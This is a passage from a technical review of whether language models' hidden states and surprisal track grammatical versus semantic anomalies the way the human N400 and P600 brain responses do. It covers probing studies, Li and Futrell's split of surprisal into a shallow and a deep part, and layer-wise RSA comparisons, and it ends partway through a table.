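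The success rate depended heavily on model size. At the end of the sentence, it was 7.8 percent in the smallest Pythia model and 94.4 percent in the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. The claim that models have a general direction for grammar therefore applies mainly to the larger ones. Some grammatical contrasts remained undetectable across models, and Jane Li and Kim do not know whether the final layer lacks the information or a difference vector is too simple to find it.

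In five of the strongest models, probes trained on English also detected some errors in French, German, Hebrew, Russian and Chinese. In the Llama models, they did nearly as well as probes trained on the language itself, but in one OLMo model and one Qwen3 model they did much worse. So patterns specific to English words can't explain most of the signal, at least in the Llama models.

### Transfer to plausibility and truth

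Jane Li and Kim then applied the grammar probes to 26 sets that contrast other properties of sentences. Only 11.2 percent of these pairings of probe and set succeeded. Probes trained on the other properties succeeded in 11.5 percent of their pairings with grammar sets. If the model had a single signal that was merely stronger for grammatical errors, this second rate should have been much higher.

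However, only three of the 26 sets contain semantic anomalies. Eleven contrast true and false statements, and nine divide acceptable sentences by ratings such as how easy they are to picture or how emotionally arousing they are. The other six compare probable, improbable, impossible and inconceivable events from *Shades of Zero*. The inconceivable events are the semantic anomalies, and three of these six sets include them.

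Transfer to plausibility could be substantial even if the average over such a mixture is low. A success rate of 11.2 percent corresponds to about 2.9 of the 26 sets, and Jane Li and Kim report that the successes were concentrated in a few sets. If all the successes were on the six plausibility sets, the success rate for plausibility would be about 49 percent, not far below the rate between grammar sets. The evidence that grammar differs from truth or vividness is therefore stronger than the evidence that it differs from plausibility.

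The grammar sets are also mixed, since two of the 40 contain violations of animacy, which are semantic anomalies. Of the 1,600 combinations, 152 pair one of these two sets with one of the other 38. These combinations would test most directly whether grammatical errors and semantic anomalies share a signal, but Jane Li and Kim do not analyse them separately.

The choice of layer is another weakness. Plausibility may be harder to read from the final layer than from the layers Lepori and colleagues chose for their vectors. If so, plausibility probes would transfer poorly in both directions even if an earlier layer had one common signal. Testing how well these probes transfer to other plausibility sets at the final layer would help to separate these explanations.

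### Improbable and implausible sentences

A grammar probe might also succeed by detecting improbable sentences, since ungrammatical ones are usually less probable. Jane Li and Kim tested this by training a probe on grammatical examples from the least probable fifth of the available sentences and ungrammatical examples from the most probable fifth. A probe that learned to detect probability would then label improbable sentences as grammatical and do badly on normal test sets.

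Accuracy hardly changed. The largest average drop in any model was 3.19 percentage points, and some models improved. Training on the opposite selection, with probable grammatical sentences and improbable ungrammatical ones, did not consistently help. This is strong evidence that the probes do not simply recover the model's output probability.

A further experiment used SCaMP, a collection of grammatical contrasts in which each set has a plausible and an implausible version. Every sentence in the implausible version is semantically anomalous because it violates a selectional restriction, whether or not it is also ungrammatical. Probes trained on plausible sentences scored an average of only 1.06 percentage points lower on the implausible ones. When a probe succeeded on a plausible set, it also succeeded on the matching implausible set 90.2 percent of the time.

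This rules out a simple alarm that any anomaly sets off completely, because such an alarm would respond equally to all the implausible sentences. It may not rule out a signal that adds up. Suppose a grammatical error and a semantic anomaly each add 2 points of oddness:

| | Plausible | Implausible |
|---|---|---|
| Grammatical | 0 | 2 |
| Ungrammatical | 2 | 4 |

A threshold of 1 separates the two plausible sentences but puts both implausible ones on the ungrammatical side, so accuracy on the implausible pair would fall to 50 percent. If the researchers first subtracted each set's own mean (1 for the plausible sentences and 3 for the implausible ones), a threshold of 0 would separate both pairs perfectly. Jane Li and Kim do subtract a mean, but their description doesn't make clear whether they use a separate one for each set. If they do, a single additive signal would also pass this test.

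### The removal test

Because grammar probes transferred to a few of the other sets, Jane Li and Kim asked whether a general signal of acceptability was doing the work. Acceptability is how natural a sentence seems to people, and it depends on plausibility and other properties as well as on grammar. The removal test subtracts from the grammar vector θ the part that points in the same direction as a vector φ for one of these other properties:

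θ′ = θ − ((θ · φ) / (φ · φ)) · φ

If θ is (3, 1) and φ is (0, 2), then θ · φ is 2 and φ · φ is 4. Half of φ is (0, 1), and subtracting it leaves θ′ = (3, 0), which is at right angles to φ. The researchers then use θ′ to classify grammatical and ungrammatical sentences. If the original probe relied entirely on general acceptability, accuracy should fall to chance. They compared three choices of φ:

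- the average of the vectors for all 26 other properties
- the one vector among the 26 that was most similar to θ, in case averaging had weakened the shared signal
- the average of 26 vectors from other grammar probes, as a control

The first two choices made little difference. With the third, the probes could not identify grammatical sentences, which shows that the subtraction can remove a signal that both vectors share. The small models were affected most, as in the probability experiment.

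The test provides less independent evidence than it appears to, because unchanged accuracy mostly confirms that θ and φ were dissimilar to begin with. If their cosine is 0.2, the subtraction leaves 98 percent of θ's length, so accuracy is unlikely to fall much. The subtraction also removes only one direction, so if the hidden states encode acceptability in several, part of it could remain in θ′. Removing all 26 vectors together would be a stricter test.

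Acevedo and colleagues ran a related test on ordinary sentences in DeepSeek-V3, and theirs also covers the opposite direction. They represented a sentence's grammar by the average hidden state of other sentences with the same sequence of parts of speech, and its meaning by the average of its translations into six languages. They then removed one of these components from the sentence's hidden state:

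| Removed | Correct part-of-speech sequence | Correct paraphrase among the three closest |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 85% | 85% |
| Meaning | 85% | 66% |
| Grammar | 10% | 90% |

On one measure, removing either the grammatical or the semantic component damaged only the matching task. On the other, the nearest-neighbour score, removing grammar also made paraphrases noticeably less similar. Grammatical information therefore survived the removal of meaning on both measures, but whether meaning survived the removal of grammar depended on the measure. The experiment shows that grammar and meaning are partly separable, but it doesn't show whether grammatical and semantic anomalies are, because the sentences contained none.

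### A probe trained on damaged sentences

In *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models*, Yingshan Susan Wang and colleagues trained a linear probe using 50,000 sentences from newspapers and books, which they damaged by inserting random words, deleting words or shuffling five neighbouring words. They didn't use linguists' examples of errors for training. They then tested the probe on six models with 1 to 9 billion parameters, using standard collections of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences.

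The probe separated grammatical from ungrammatical sentences better than string probability did. In the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2, it scored the grammatical sentence higher in 88 percent of BLiMP's pairs, compared with 75 percent for probability. When the researchers pooled the sentences from all the pairs, the probe scored a random grammatical sentence above a random ungrammatical one 79 percent of the time, compared with 58 percent for probability.

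On pairs that differed only in plausibility, such as "The actor won the award" and "The actor won the battle", string probability did substantially better than the probe, reversing the earlier result. If both measured the same kind of oddness and the probe was more accurate, the probe should have done better on both tasks. This reversal is therefore harder to explain with a single signal than a difference in depth would be.

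Although the probe learned from severely damaged sentences, it also detected subtle grammatical errors. For subject-verb agreement in the same Gemma model, it was right in 95 percent of pairs, compared with 83 percent for probability. Its poor result on plausibility is therefore not explained by a general insensitivity to subtle problems. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that random insertions can make a sentence implausible as well as ungrammatical, but this should have made the probe more sensitive to plausibility, so it does not explain the poor result either.

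The probe's scores correlated only moderately with the sentences' log probabilities, at 0.23 to 0.31 on BLiMP, and adding the log probability to the probe did not consistently improve it. However, a second probe could recover much of the log probability from the same layer's hidden states. These hidden states therefore contain information about both grammaticality and probability, which are different quantities.

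Jane Li and Kim also cite Duan and colleagues (2025), who directly compared hidden states for grammatical and ungrammatical sentence pairs to study how specialisation for particular syntactic phenomena emerges. This work supports the existence of systematic grammatical signals, but it provides less evidence about whether those signals are separate from semantic ones because it focuses on specialisation within syntax.

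### Classification and intervention

The removal test changes only the probe, not the model's computation, so it does not show that the model uses grammaticality and acceptability separately. To show that, researchers would have to change the grammatical direction while the model runs. This should alter the model's preference between "The cats annoy Tim" and "The cats annoys Tim" but leave its preference between "cold water" and "cold laptops" almost unchanged. Changing the plausibility direction should alter the second preference and leave the first almost unchanged.

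Existing interventions cover parts of this test. Kumon and Yanaka (2026), in *Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models*, manipulated components they had identified as syntactic and improved the models' performance on acceptability benchmarks. The improvement suggests that these components influence grammatical judgments, but it does not show that plausibility has a separate mechanism. Lepori and colleagues' steering experiment changed how plausible the generated text was, but did not test whether steering also changed grammatical preferences.

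In their intervention, Hardy and Padó found no features common to all the grammatical phenomena they tested. That result is compatible with a general direction for grammar if the direction combines many narrower features. A difference vector averages over everything that distinguishes the two classes, so it can generalise across phenomena even when no single feature does. Grammatical errors would then differ from semantic anomalies as a group, without the model having a single detector for each kind.

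## Can a model's word probabilities predict both brain responses?

In ordinary sentences, a word's surprisal predicts the size of the N400 fairly well, but the evidence that it predicts the P600 is weak and inconsistent. In some experiments only one of the two responses changes, so a single number per word cannot predict both. One proposal therefore splits surprisal into two parts, one for each response. It reproduces many of the brain findings, though it was adjusted to each experiment.

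To test such claims, researchers compute the surprisal of each word in a text and record people's brain responses as they read it. They then fit a regression to see whether the voltage in a component's time window changes with surprisal.

### Surprisal and the N400

Frank, Otten and colleagues (2015), in *The ERP response to the amount of information conveyed by words*, recorded the brain responses of 24 people reading 205 sentences from three little-known novels. They computed surprisal with three older types of model: one based on counts of word sequences, a recurrent neural network, and a grammar with probabilities attached to its rules. To guard against chance findings, they looked for links between surprisal and brain responses in half of the participants and tested those links on the other half.

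Only the link between surprisal and the N400 was reliable. When surprisal rose by one standard deviation, the N400 grew by about 0.2 microvolts. Models that predicted English better also predicted the N400 better. Surprisal had no reliable effect on the P600, but the sentences contained no anomalies, so the P600 may have varied little.

*Cloze probability, predictability ratings, and computational estimates for 205 English sentences* (De Varda, Marelli and Amenta, 2023) reanalysed the same recordings using seven transformers, the type of network that includes BERT, GPT-2 and most later language models. The seven models had 124 million to 2.7 billion parameters. Surprisal from all of them predicted the voltage in the P600 window, and the larger models tended to predict it better.

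However, the effect was in the wrong direction. The P600 is a positive component, so the voltage should rise with surprisal, but in de Varda and colleagues' regressions it fell, as it does for the N400. The P600 window started at 500 milliseconds, when the N400 window ended, and its 18 electrodes included all 12 used for the N400. The result is therefore weak evidence of a link with the P600 itself, because an N400 that had not yet faded could produce it.

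*Distinct social-linguistic processing between humans and large audio-language models* (2025) also linked surprisal to the N400 but not the P600, using spoken language. It added surprisal from the model Qwen2-Audio to an analysis of Wu and Cai's EEG recordings. Surprisal predicted the voltage from 300 to 600 milliseconds but not from 600 to 1,000.

The strongest case for surprisal as an explanation of the N400 comes from Michaelov, Bardolph and colleagues (2024), in *Strong Prediction*. Fifty people read sentences built from 125 beginnings, each with four possible endings. For example, "On his vacation, he got some much needed…" could end in:

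- "rest", the ending people most often supplied
- "relaxation", which is unlikely but related to "rest"
- "sun", which is equally unlikely and not related to "rest"
- "airlines", which is implausible

The N400 was smallest for endings like "rest" and largest for endings like "airlines". It was also smaller for endings like "relaxation" than for those like "sun", although people supplied both kinds equally rarely and found them equally plausible. Researchers had often attributed such differences to separate effects of expectancy, plausibility and similarity of meaning.

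Surprisal from GPT-3, a model with 175 billion parameters, predicted the N400 better than any other single continuous measure. It was slightly better than people's plausibility ratings and much better than the share of people who supplied the word. Adding plausibility or the word's similarity to the preceding text did not improve a regression that already included surprisal. Michaelov and colleagues conclude that the apparently different N400 effects all come from how predictable a word is. Their study did not examine the P600, and its sentences did not systematically set expectancy against association.

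### Three experiments that separate expectancy from association

In ordinary text, likely words are usually also related to what came before, so a measure of either likelihood or relatedness will predict the N400. Krieger and colleagues therefore used three German experiments designed to separate the two. The first is the study in which a lumberjack sharpens or eats an axe. The second is the study in which John opens a menu after entering a restaurant, leaving the restaurant or entering an apartment.

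In the third, a story mentions a tourist several times, so the word "tourist" is strongly associated with the context. The next sentence says that someone dismissed, weighed or signed the tourist. The 30 participants had about the same N400 in all three versions, but their P600 grew as the sentence became less plausible, from "dismissed" to "weighed" to "signed".

Krieger and colleagues computed surprisal with three models that others had adapted from English to German: LeoLM, with 13 billion parameters, and two versions of GerPT-2, with 876 million and 176 million. They then fitted a separate regression for each participant, electrode and moment in time:

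voltage = β₀ + β₁ · surprisal + error

The regression has no variable for which version of a sentence the participant read. The researchers used it to estimate the voltage in every trial, then averaged the estimates for each version. If surprisal explains a component, these averages should differ between versions in the same way as the averages of the recorded voltages.

This test is stricter than asking whether surprisal significantly predicts the brain responses. In an overall analysis, surprisal significantly predicted both components in all three experiments, except that the smallest model's surprisal did not significantly predict the N400 in the tourist experiment. Yet the estimated waves often had the wrong pattern, as the table shows. The table gives the P600 results for the menu experiment after correction for overlap with the N400.

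| Experiment | Component | People's response | Estimate from surprisal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Axe | N400 | Larger after "ate", and larger after a movie than after stacking wood | Broadly right for the two larger models, poorer for the smallest |
| Axe | P600 | Larger after "ate" only | Larger after "ate" for the two larger models, with a small false effect of the movie; almost no differences for the smallest |
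| Menu | N400 | Larger only in the apartment story | LeoLM wrongly gives a larger N400 when John has left the restaurant; the smallest model does not |
| Menu | P600 | Larger in both implausible stories | Not adequately reproduced by any model |
| Tourist | N400 | No difference | A small false increase for the two larger models, less noticeable for the smallest |
| Tourist | P600 | Grows from "dismissed" to "weighed" to "signed" | Larger for both implausible verbs, but no increase from "weighed" to "signed" |

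Surprisal also underestimated the size of the brain effects in every experiment.

The menu results show why a good match with the N400 can be misleading. The smallest model matched people's N400 best because its surprisal for "menu" was almost the same whether John had entered the restaurant or left it. LeoLM's surprisal was higher when he had left, which is correct as a prediction about the text but doesn't match the N400. Krieger and colleagues suggest that small models rely on association when they haven't learned enough about events.

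They conclude that the P600 reflects a word's true improbability better than the N400 does, and they expect better language models to predict the P600 more accurately. The evidence for this is mixed. LeoLM's surprisal fitted the P600 best in the first two experiments, but the smallest model's did in the third. LeoLM was also trained on about 30 times as much German text as the other two models, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of model size.

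### Why one number cannot fit both responses

Better models might predict the P600 more accurately, but they could not remove the conflict in the menu experiment. In a regression with surprisal as the only predictor, the estimated difference between two versions is the slope multiplied by the difference in their average surprisal. Let b be the slope for the N400 and k the slope for the P600. If s is the average surprisal of "menu" in each story, a perfect fit would require:

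b · (s_left − s_entered) = 0

b · (s_apartment − s_entered) ≠ 0

k · (s_left − s_entered) ≠ 0

The second line means b cannot be zero, so the first line requires "menu" to have the same surprisal whether John has left the restaurant or entered it. The third expression is then also zero for any k, and the equations predict no P600 effect. The same problem arises if the N400 follows a curve instead of a straight line, as long as it keeps growing with surprisal.

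Grammatical errors cause a related problem. Rachel Ryskin and colleagues recorded people's brain responses as they read sentences such as "The storyteller could turn any incident into an amusing anecdote". Each sentence also had three versions with an anomalous last word. The table gives GPT-2's average surprisal for each kind of ending, in nats (1 nat is about 1.44 bits).

| Ending | GPT-2 surprisal | People's response |
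|---|---|---|
| "anecdote" | 5.2 | Baseline |
| "anecdotes" | 7.5 | P600 |
| "antidote" | 8.5 | Smaller N400 than "hearse", smaller P600 than "anecdotes" |
| "hearse" | 8.7 | N400 |

The three anomalies rank in the same order by surprisal as by N400 size, and in the opposite order by P600 size. The grammatical error, for example, has the largest P600 but the lowest surprisal.

Slaats and Martin (2025), in *What's surprising about surprisal*, use simulations to argue that surprisal can fit human data well and still be a poor basis for theories of how comprehension works. Predicting both the N400 and the P600 requires a second quantity. Researchers can look for it in a model's hidden layers or try to get it by splitting surprisal into parts.

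### A shallow part and a deep part

In *Decomposition of surprisal*, Jiaxuan Li and Richard Futrell (2024) divide surprisal into two parts. They assume that readers first process a word roughly and then more thoroughly. Someone who expects "anecdote" and sees "antidote" may at first take it for "anecdote". The N400 would reflect the effort of reaching this shallow interpretation, and the P600 the remaining effort of registering the actual word.

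To calculate the two parts, let *c* be the context, *x* the word on the page and *w* the word the reader takes it to be. The model has three ingredients:

- The prior, p₀(w | c), is how likely each word is before the reader sees the next one. Li and Futrell take it from GPT-2.
- The distortion, d(w, x), measures how bad it is to take *x* for *w*. It adds the number of letter changes between the two to eight times their distance in meaning, and is 0 when they are the same word. The full version also allows two words to swap places, at a cost that depends on how far apart they are.
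- The depth, λ, is a number that sets how much weight the reader gives to the printed word compared with the prior.

A representation policy gives the probability that the reader takes *x* for each possible *w*. Li and Futrell look for the policy with the lowest average distortion for a given amount of processing. They measure processing by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the amount by which one set of probabilities differs from another:

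D(p ‖ p₀) = Σ p(w) · ln(p(w) / p₀(w))

It is 0 when the reader keeps the prior unchanged. The best policy minimises the average distortion plus the divergence divided by λ:

Σ p(w) · d(w, x) + (1/λ) · D(p ‖ p₀)

Taking the derivative with respect to each p(w), while keeping the probabilities' sum at 1, shows that ln(p(w) / p₀(w)) must equal −λ · d(w, x) plus a constant. The policy is therefore:

p_λ(w | c, x) = p₀(w | c) · e^(−λ · d(w, x)) / Z

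Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. (The published version of the quantity to minimise subtracts λ times the divergence, which would not lead to this policy, so it probably contains a misprint.)

If λ is 0, the reader ignores the printed word and keeps the prior. As λ grows without limit, the policy approaches p_∞, which gives the printed word a probability of 1. The divergence of p_∞ from the prior then has only one term, 1 · ln(1 / p₀(x | c)), and this is the word's ordinary surprisal. A shallow interpretation lies between these extremes, and it divides the surprisal in two:

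shallow part = D(p_λ ‖ p₀)

deep part = D(p_∞ ‖ p₀) − D(p_λ ‖ p₀)

Li and Futrell propose that the N400 is proportional to the shallow part and the P600 to the deep part, each with its own positive constant.

The policy can also describe error correction. If e^(−d) is the probability that a speaker who means *w* produces *x*, then with λ = 1 the policy is Bayes' rule and gives the probability that the speaker meant *w*. A reader correcting errors has seen the word clearly but doubts that it was the one intended, whereas Li and Futrell's reader has only partly processed it. Li and Futrell argue that their version explains more naturally why the P600 comes after the N400.

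### "Antidote" and "hearse"

An example with invented numbers shows how the division works. After "The storyteller could turn any incident into an amusing…", suppose the prior probability is 0.9 for "anecdote", 0.001 for the word that appears and 0.099 for all other words combined. These other words have a distortion of 10, and λ is 1. The total surprisal is −ln 0.001 = 6.91 nats, whichever word appears.

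Suppose the word is "antidote", with a distortion of 3 from "anecdote". Multiplying each prior probability by e^(−d) gives:

- "anecdote": 0.9 · e^(−3) = 0.0448
- "antidote": 0.001 · e^0 = 0.001
- other words: 0.099 · e^(−10) = 0.0000045

These add up to 0.0458. Dividing each by the sum gives "anecdote" a probability of 0.978 and "antidote" 0.0218, with almost nothing for the rest. The shallow part is then:

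0.978 · ln(0.978 / 0.9) + 0.0218 · ln(0.0218 / 0.001) − 0.001 ≈ 0.15

The last number is the contribution of the other words. The deep part is 6.91 − 0.15 = 6.76. If the word is "hearse" instead, with a distortion of 9 from "anecdote", the result is very different:

| Printed word | Taken for "anecdote" | Taken for the printed word | Shallow part | Deep part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "antidote" | 97.8% | 2.2% | 0.15 | 6.76 |
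| "hearse" | 10.0% | 89.6% | 5.86 | 1.05 |

The model predicts mainly a P600 for "antidote" and mainly an N400 for "hearse", even though the two words have the same surprisal. Readers showed both components for words like "antidote". The model can produce both if the distortion is larger. For instance, with a distortion of 6 between "antidote" and "anecdote", the shallow part would be 1.58 and the deep part 5.33.

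### Comparison with recorded responses

Li and Futrell tested the model on seven sets of published ERP results, using GPT-2 for the prior. The table shows a selection. The last two columns give the increase, in nats, over the acceptable version of the same sentence.

| Anomaly | People's response | Shallow part | Deep part |
|---|---|---|---|
| "an amusing hearse" | N400 | +4.21 | +0.13 |
| "an amusing anecdotes" | P600 | +0.52 | +1.71 |
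| "an amusing antidote" | N400 and P600 | +2.10 | +1.31 |
| "The hearty meal was devouring" | P600 | +1.19 | +1.56 |
| "The dusty tabletop was devouring" | N400 | +4.23 | +0.15 |
| Borrowing a "hook" from the library | N400 and P600 | +4.93 | +0.93 |
| Borrowing a "sofa" from the library | N400 | +5.75 | +0.08 |
| Lifeguards cautioned the "drawer" | N400 and P600 | +5.39 | +2.12 |
| Lifeguards cautioned the "trainees" | N400 | +4.37 | +0.55 |
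| The customer served the waitress | P600 | +1.01 | +0.70 |
| Two anomalies, "reported the robbery markets" | N400 and P600 | +6.33 | +0.53 |

The model correctly distinguishes the meal sentence from the tabletop sentence, although both contain the anomalous verb "devouring". Changing it to "devoured" is a small edit in both sentences, but the result makes sense only for the meal. Similarly, "hook" looks like the expected word "book" and has a deep part that "sofa" lacks.

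The model is more clearly wrong about the role reversal, because it assigns a substantial shallow part and people showed no N400. Li and Futrell attribute this error to GPT-2, whose average surprisal was practically the same for the reversed and normal sentences (5.49 and 5.50). The model also assigns "trainees" a small deep part, although people showed no P600, and it cannot represent the positivity that such words produced at the front of the head.

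Li and Futrell think the deep part is too small for the sentences with two anomalies. They attribute this to their choice of alternatives, which included "the robbery masterminds" but not "the robbery to markets". The problem may be less serious than they think, because Darnell's working paper on the original experiment found only a marginal P600 in such sentences.

For three of the seven sets, Li and Futrell also had recordings of individual trials. The table gives t-values, which measure an effect's strength relative to its uncertainty, and marks significant results with an asterisk. The first two sets come from Wing-Yee Chow and colleagues' work on role reversals and related sentences.

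| Recordings | N400 from shallow part | N400 from whole surprisal | P600 from deep part | P600 from whole surprisal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chow and colleagues, reversed roles | −2.17* | −2.10* | 2.14* | 1.54 |
| Chow and colleagues, swapped words | −2.60* | −1.80 | 1.55 | 1.15 |
| Ryskin and colleagues | −7.32* | −6.71* | 2.79* | −0.54 |

The shallow part of surprisal predicts the N400 only slightly better than whole surprisal does. The main gain is for the P600, which the deep part predicts in two of the three sets and whole surprisal doesn't predict in any.

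Li and Futrell also compared their model with an account by Fitz and Chang, who link the P600 to how much a network would change when learning from an unexpected word. This measure, calculated with GPT-2, gave the right order of P600 effects in two studies but not in the others.

The model also predicts that, for a given surprisal, a larger N400 should come with a smaller P600. This trade-off was very strong in all three sets of recordings, but it adds little support for the model because any slow drift in the voltage would also produce it. A downward drift, for example, makes the N400 look larger and the later P600 look smaller.

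### The model's free choices

Changing λ can turn a predicted N400 into a predicted P600. In the invented example, halving λ from 1 to 0.5 changes the two parts for "hearse" from 5.86 and 1.05 to 0.31 and 6.60. Li and Futrell chose λ separately for each experiment, with values from 0.6 to 2, by seeing which gave the best pattern. They chose the weight of 8 for distance in meaning in the same way, but kept it fixed across experiments.

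They argue that depth may vary with the task and the materials. For instance, they used a lower λ for anomalies that followed a longer story than for those in single sentences, reasoning that a rich context makes readers rely more on their expectations. This is plausible, but the lower λ also helps the model reproduce the P600 that people showed only with the longer stories. Fixing λ in advance for a new experiment would be a much stronger test.

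The calculation also needs a list of words or sentences that the reader might have perceived. Li and Futrell asked GPT-3 for ten corrections of each test sentence, telling it that the final word was wrong and giving it four examples. One example, "The hearty meal was devouring", came from an experiment they were modelling, and another had someone borrowing a "hook" from a library. These examples may have helped GPT-3 find the right corrections in the two corresponding experiments.

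Two other ways of building the list gave similar patterns for many of the averages but weaker results for individual trials. The first list contained only the anomalous sentence and its acceptable version. The second was built from hundreds of words with similar spelling, similar meaning or a high probability in the context. With either list, the shallow and deep parts no longer predicted Chow and colleagues' recordings. The shallow part still predicted the N400 in Ryskin and colleagues' data, but the deep part predicted their P600 only with the first list.

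A short list also makes the total surprisal too low, because the calculation divides all the probability among the listed candidates and so overstates the printed word's probability. For endings like "antidote", the two parts add up to 4.03 nats, while GPT-2's surprisal is 8.49. The simulations therefore divide a smaller quantity than the word's whole surprisal, which the theory divides between the components.

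An earlier version, Li and Futrell's *A unified information-theoretic model of EEG signatures of human language processing* (2022), modelled only Ryskin and colleagues' experiment and had similar difficulties with grammar. Because GPT-2 gives grammatical errors a lower surprisal than semantic anomalies, Li and Futrell had to penalise spelling changes extremely heavily before the model would correct "anecdotes" to "anecdote". A related paper, *An information-theoretic model of shallow and deep language comprehension* (2024), also applies the idea of increasing depth to reading times, using sentences that mislead readers about their structure.

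### Predictions for the three kinds of anomaly

In Li and Futrell's model, the response depends on whether a more plausible sentence is similar to the one being read. This resembles Darnell's suggestion that the N400 and P600 reflect how easy a sentence is to repair.

- A morphosyntactic anomaly should mainly raise the P600. Changing one inflection repairs it, so the correct sentence is always close in both spelling and meaning. In the invented example, "anecdotes" with a distortion of 1 from "anecdote" would have a shallow part of 0.11 and a deep part of 6.80.
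- A semantic anomaly should mainly raise the N400 when no sensible alternative is close, as with the dusty tabletop. When one is close, as with the hearty meal, it should raise the P600 instead, and at intermediate distances it should raise both.
- A commonsense anomaly should follow the same rule. Swapping two nouns turns "the customer served the waitress" into a typical event, so the P600 should dominate. Someone who says "Checkmate" and is getting good at "monopoly" should produce an N400, because "monopoly" does not look like "chess".

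The model therefore gives only morphosyntactic anomalies a characteristic response.

Errors by foreign speakers are harder for the model to explain. The P600 to mistakes such as "het cultuur" for "de cultuur" disappeared when the speaker was foreign. If listeners expect such a mistake, the natural change to the model is to lower the mistake's distortion, but lowering it from 3 to 1 only moves the deep part from 6.76 to 6.80. The model would also need to make the mistake more probable in the prior, which would reduce the mistake's total surprisal.

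The story in which John leaves a restaurant and then opens the menu would be a demanding test of Li and Futrell's model. No word that looks like "menu" fits the story much better, and turning "left" into "entered" means changing several letters. The model should therefore predict mainly an N400 if the surprisal of "menu" rises, and little response of either kind if it does not. People showed a P600 and no increase in the N400. Li and Futrell did not include this experiment, so we don't yet know whether dividing surprisal into two parts can explain this result, which total surprisal cannot.

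## Do early and late layers match the N400 and P600?

The difference between early and late layers only partly matches the difference between the N400 and the P600. Early layers carry more information about a word's association with its context, and deeper layers carry more about how expected the word is, which fits one account of the two brain responses. But both responses match deeper layers better than early ones, and the depth that best fits the N400 varies with the model, the sentences and the method.

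### Depth as time

A model processes a word in one layer after another, and the brain responds to a word over several hundred milliseconds. If earlier layers correspond to earlier brain activity, the layers that resemble the N400 should come before those that resemble the P600.

Language models seem to register grammatical errors before semantic anomalies, the reverse of the order in people. In people, semantic anomalies typically raise the N400 and grammatical errors the later P600. If models followed the same order, "the house eats the sandwich" should stand out in an earlier layer than "the boy eat the sandwich". But in RoBERTa, grammatical errors raised layerwise surprisal in earlier layers than most semantic anomalies did. In Phi-2, a probe struggled to detect semantic anomalies in the lowest third of the layers and improved sharply only in the middle ones.

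The P600 may reflect what happens after the brain detects an error, such as an attempt to repair the sentence. The brain might then register the wrong ending much earlier, without a visible change at the scalp. This could defend the analogy, but it would also weaken it, because the layer where an error becomes readable would correspond to an event that the ERP doesn't show.

A better defence of the comparison matches layers with processes instead of kinds of anomaly. On the retrieval-integration account, the N400 depends on association and expectancy, while the P600 depends on expectancy alone. Models would follow the same order as the brain responses if they represented association in early layers and expectancy in deeper ones, whatever kind of error a sentence contained.

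### Comparing patterns of similarity

A hidden state may contain thousands of numbers, while an EEG provides a few dozen voltages, so researchers cannot compare them directly. Representational similarity analysis (RSA) compares the differences between sentences instead:

1. For every pair of sentences, measure how far apart the model's hidden states are at one layer.
2. For the same pairs, measure how far apart the brain responses are.
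3. Correlate the two lists of distances.

Take three versions of the sentence about the lumberjack and the axe. In version A he sharpened the axe after stacking wood, in version B he sharpened it after watching a movie, and in version C he ate it after stacking wood. (The German original has "before" in place of "after", which makes no difference here.) Suppose the average voltage in the P600 window is 1 microvolt for A, 1 for B and 3 for C, and that two layers of a model give these invented distances:

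| Pair | Difference in P600 | Distance at an early layer | Distance at a deep layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| A and C | 2 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| B and C | 2 | 0.7 | 0.7 |

The early layer mainly separates the movie from the wood, and its distances correlate at −0.33 with the P600 differences. The deep layer mainly separates eating from sharpening, and its distances correlate at 0.98 with them. Researchers can also replace the brain responses with ratings of association or expectancy to find out which of the two a layer tracks.

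Correlations with real recordings are much lower. In *Contextualized Representations from LLMs Explain Unique Variance in Language Processing*, Xiao, Duan and colleagues (2026) applied RSA to surprisal and the N400 in data from 492 people. The correlation was about 0.3 after they accounted for the share of people who supplied each word in a completion test.

RSA also does not measure the direction of an effect. Voltages of 3, 3 and 1 differ from each other by the same amounts as voltages of 1, 1 and 3, so a high correlation does not show that the P600 grows when a word is unexpected.

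### Association in early layers, expectancy in deeper ones

*LLMs Electrified* (2026) applied RSA to a German ERP study in which the N400 responded to both association and expectancy, and the P600 only to expectancy. Aurnhammer and colleagues had found this pattern in their axe experiment. Earlier layers correlated more strongly with association, and deeper layers with expectancy. The early and intermediate layers correlated more strongly with the N400 than with the P600, but the correlations with both components kept rising in the deeper layers.

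The researchers consider this consistent with separate stages of retrieval and integration, and the shift from association to expectancy supports that view. The continued rise of the N400 correlation is harder to reconcile with the idea that layer depth corresponds to processing time, because if the layers followed a sequence of stages, we would expect the match with the N400 to fade as the match with the P600 grew. A simpler explanation, which doesn't involve timing, is that both components depend on expectancy, so a layer that represents expectancy well will match both.

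The design of the axe experiment suggests another explanation for the shift. The words that change the association ("stacked the wood" or "watched the movie") come just before "the axe", while the verb that changes the expectancy ("sharpened" or "ate") comes near the start of the sentence. Lower layers tend to specialise in local context, so the shift from association to expectancy could partly be a shift from nearby words to distant ones.

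Expectancy is also confounded with association in these sentences. Aurnhammer and colleagues asked people how closely the target noun, such as "axe", was related to the main verb, and these ratings correlated at 0.85 with the share of people who supplied that noun. Ratings of how closely the target noun was related to the noun in the middle clause correlated at only 0.03 with that share. Deep layers that seem to track expectancy might therefore be tracking how closely "axe" is related to "sharpened". Sentences that varied expectancy and association at the same distance from the target noun would help to separate these explanations.

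### Word predictions from inner layers

Kuribayashi and colleagues compared human data with each layer's word predictions instead of its hidden states. They used 30 models from the GPT-2, OPT, Pythia, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 families, with 14 million to 72 billion parameters. They obtained probabilities from the inner layers with the logit lens and the tuned lens. The tuned lens applies a correction trained on the model's final predictions, so it uses no human data.

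They then fitted two regressions to each human measure. The first used the length and frequency of the word and its two predecessors, along with the predecessors' surprisal. The second added the surprisal of the word itself. The layer's score is the improvement in fit:

gain = log-likelihood with the word's surprisal − log-likelihood without it

The human measures, each from a different kind of experiment, were gaze duration, self-paced reading time, Maze response time and the N400. Gaze duration is the time the eyes spend on a word before first leaving it. In self-paced reading, people press a button to see each new word. In the Maze task, they choose which of two words can continue the sentence.

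The table shows results for the ZuCo corpus, the Natural Stories corpus, and the sentences from novels that Frank and colleagues used. Each number is the average gain, multiplied by 1,000, for one fifth of the layers. The probabilities come from the logit lens, except in the last row.

| Texts and measure | First fifth | Second | Third | Fourth | Last fifth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
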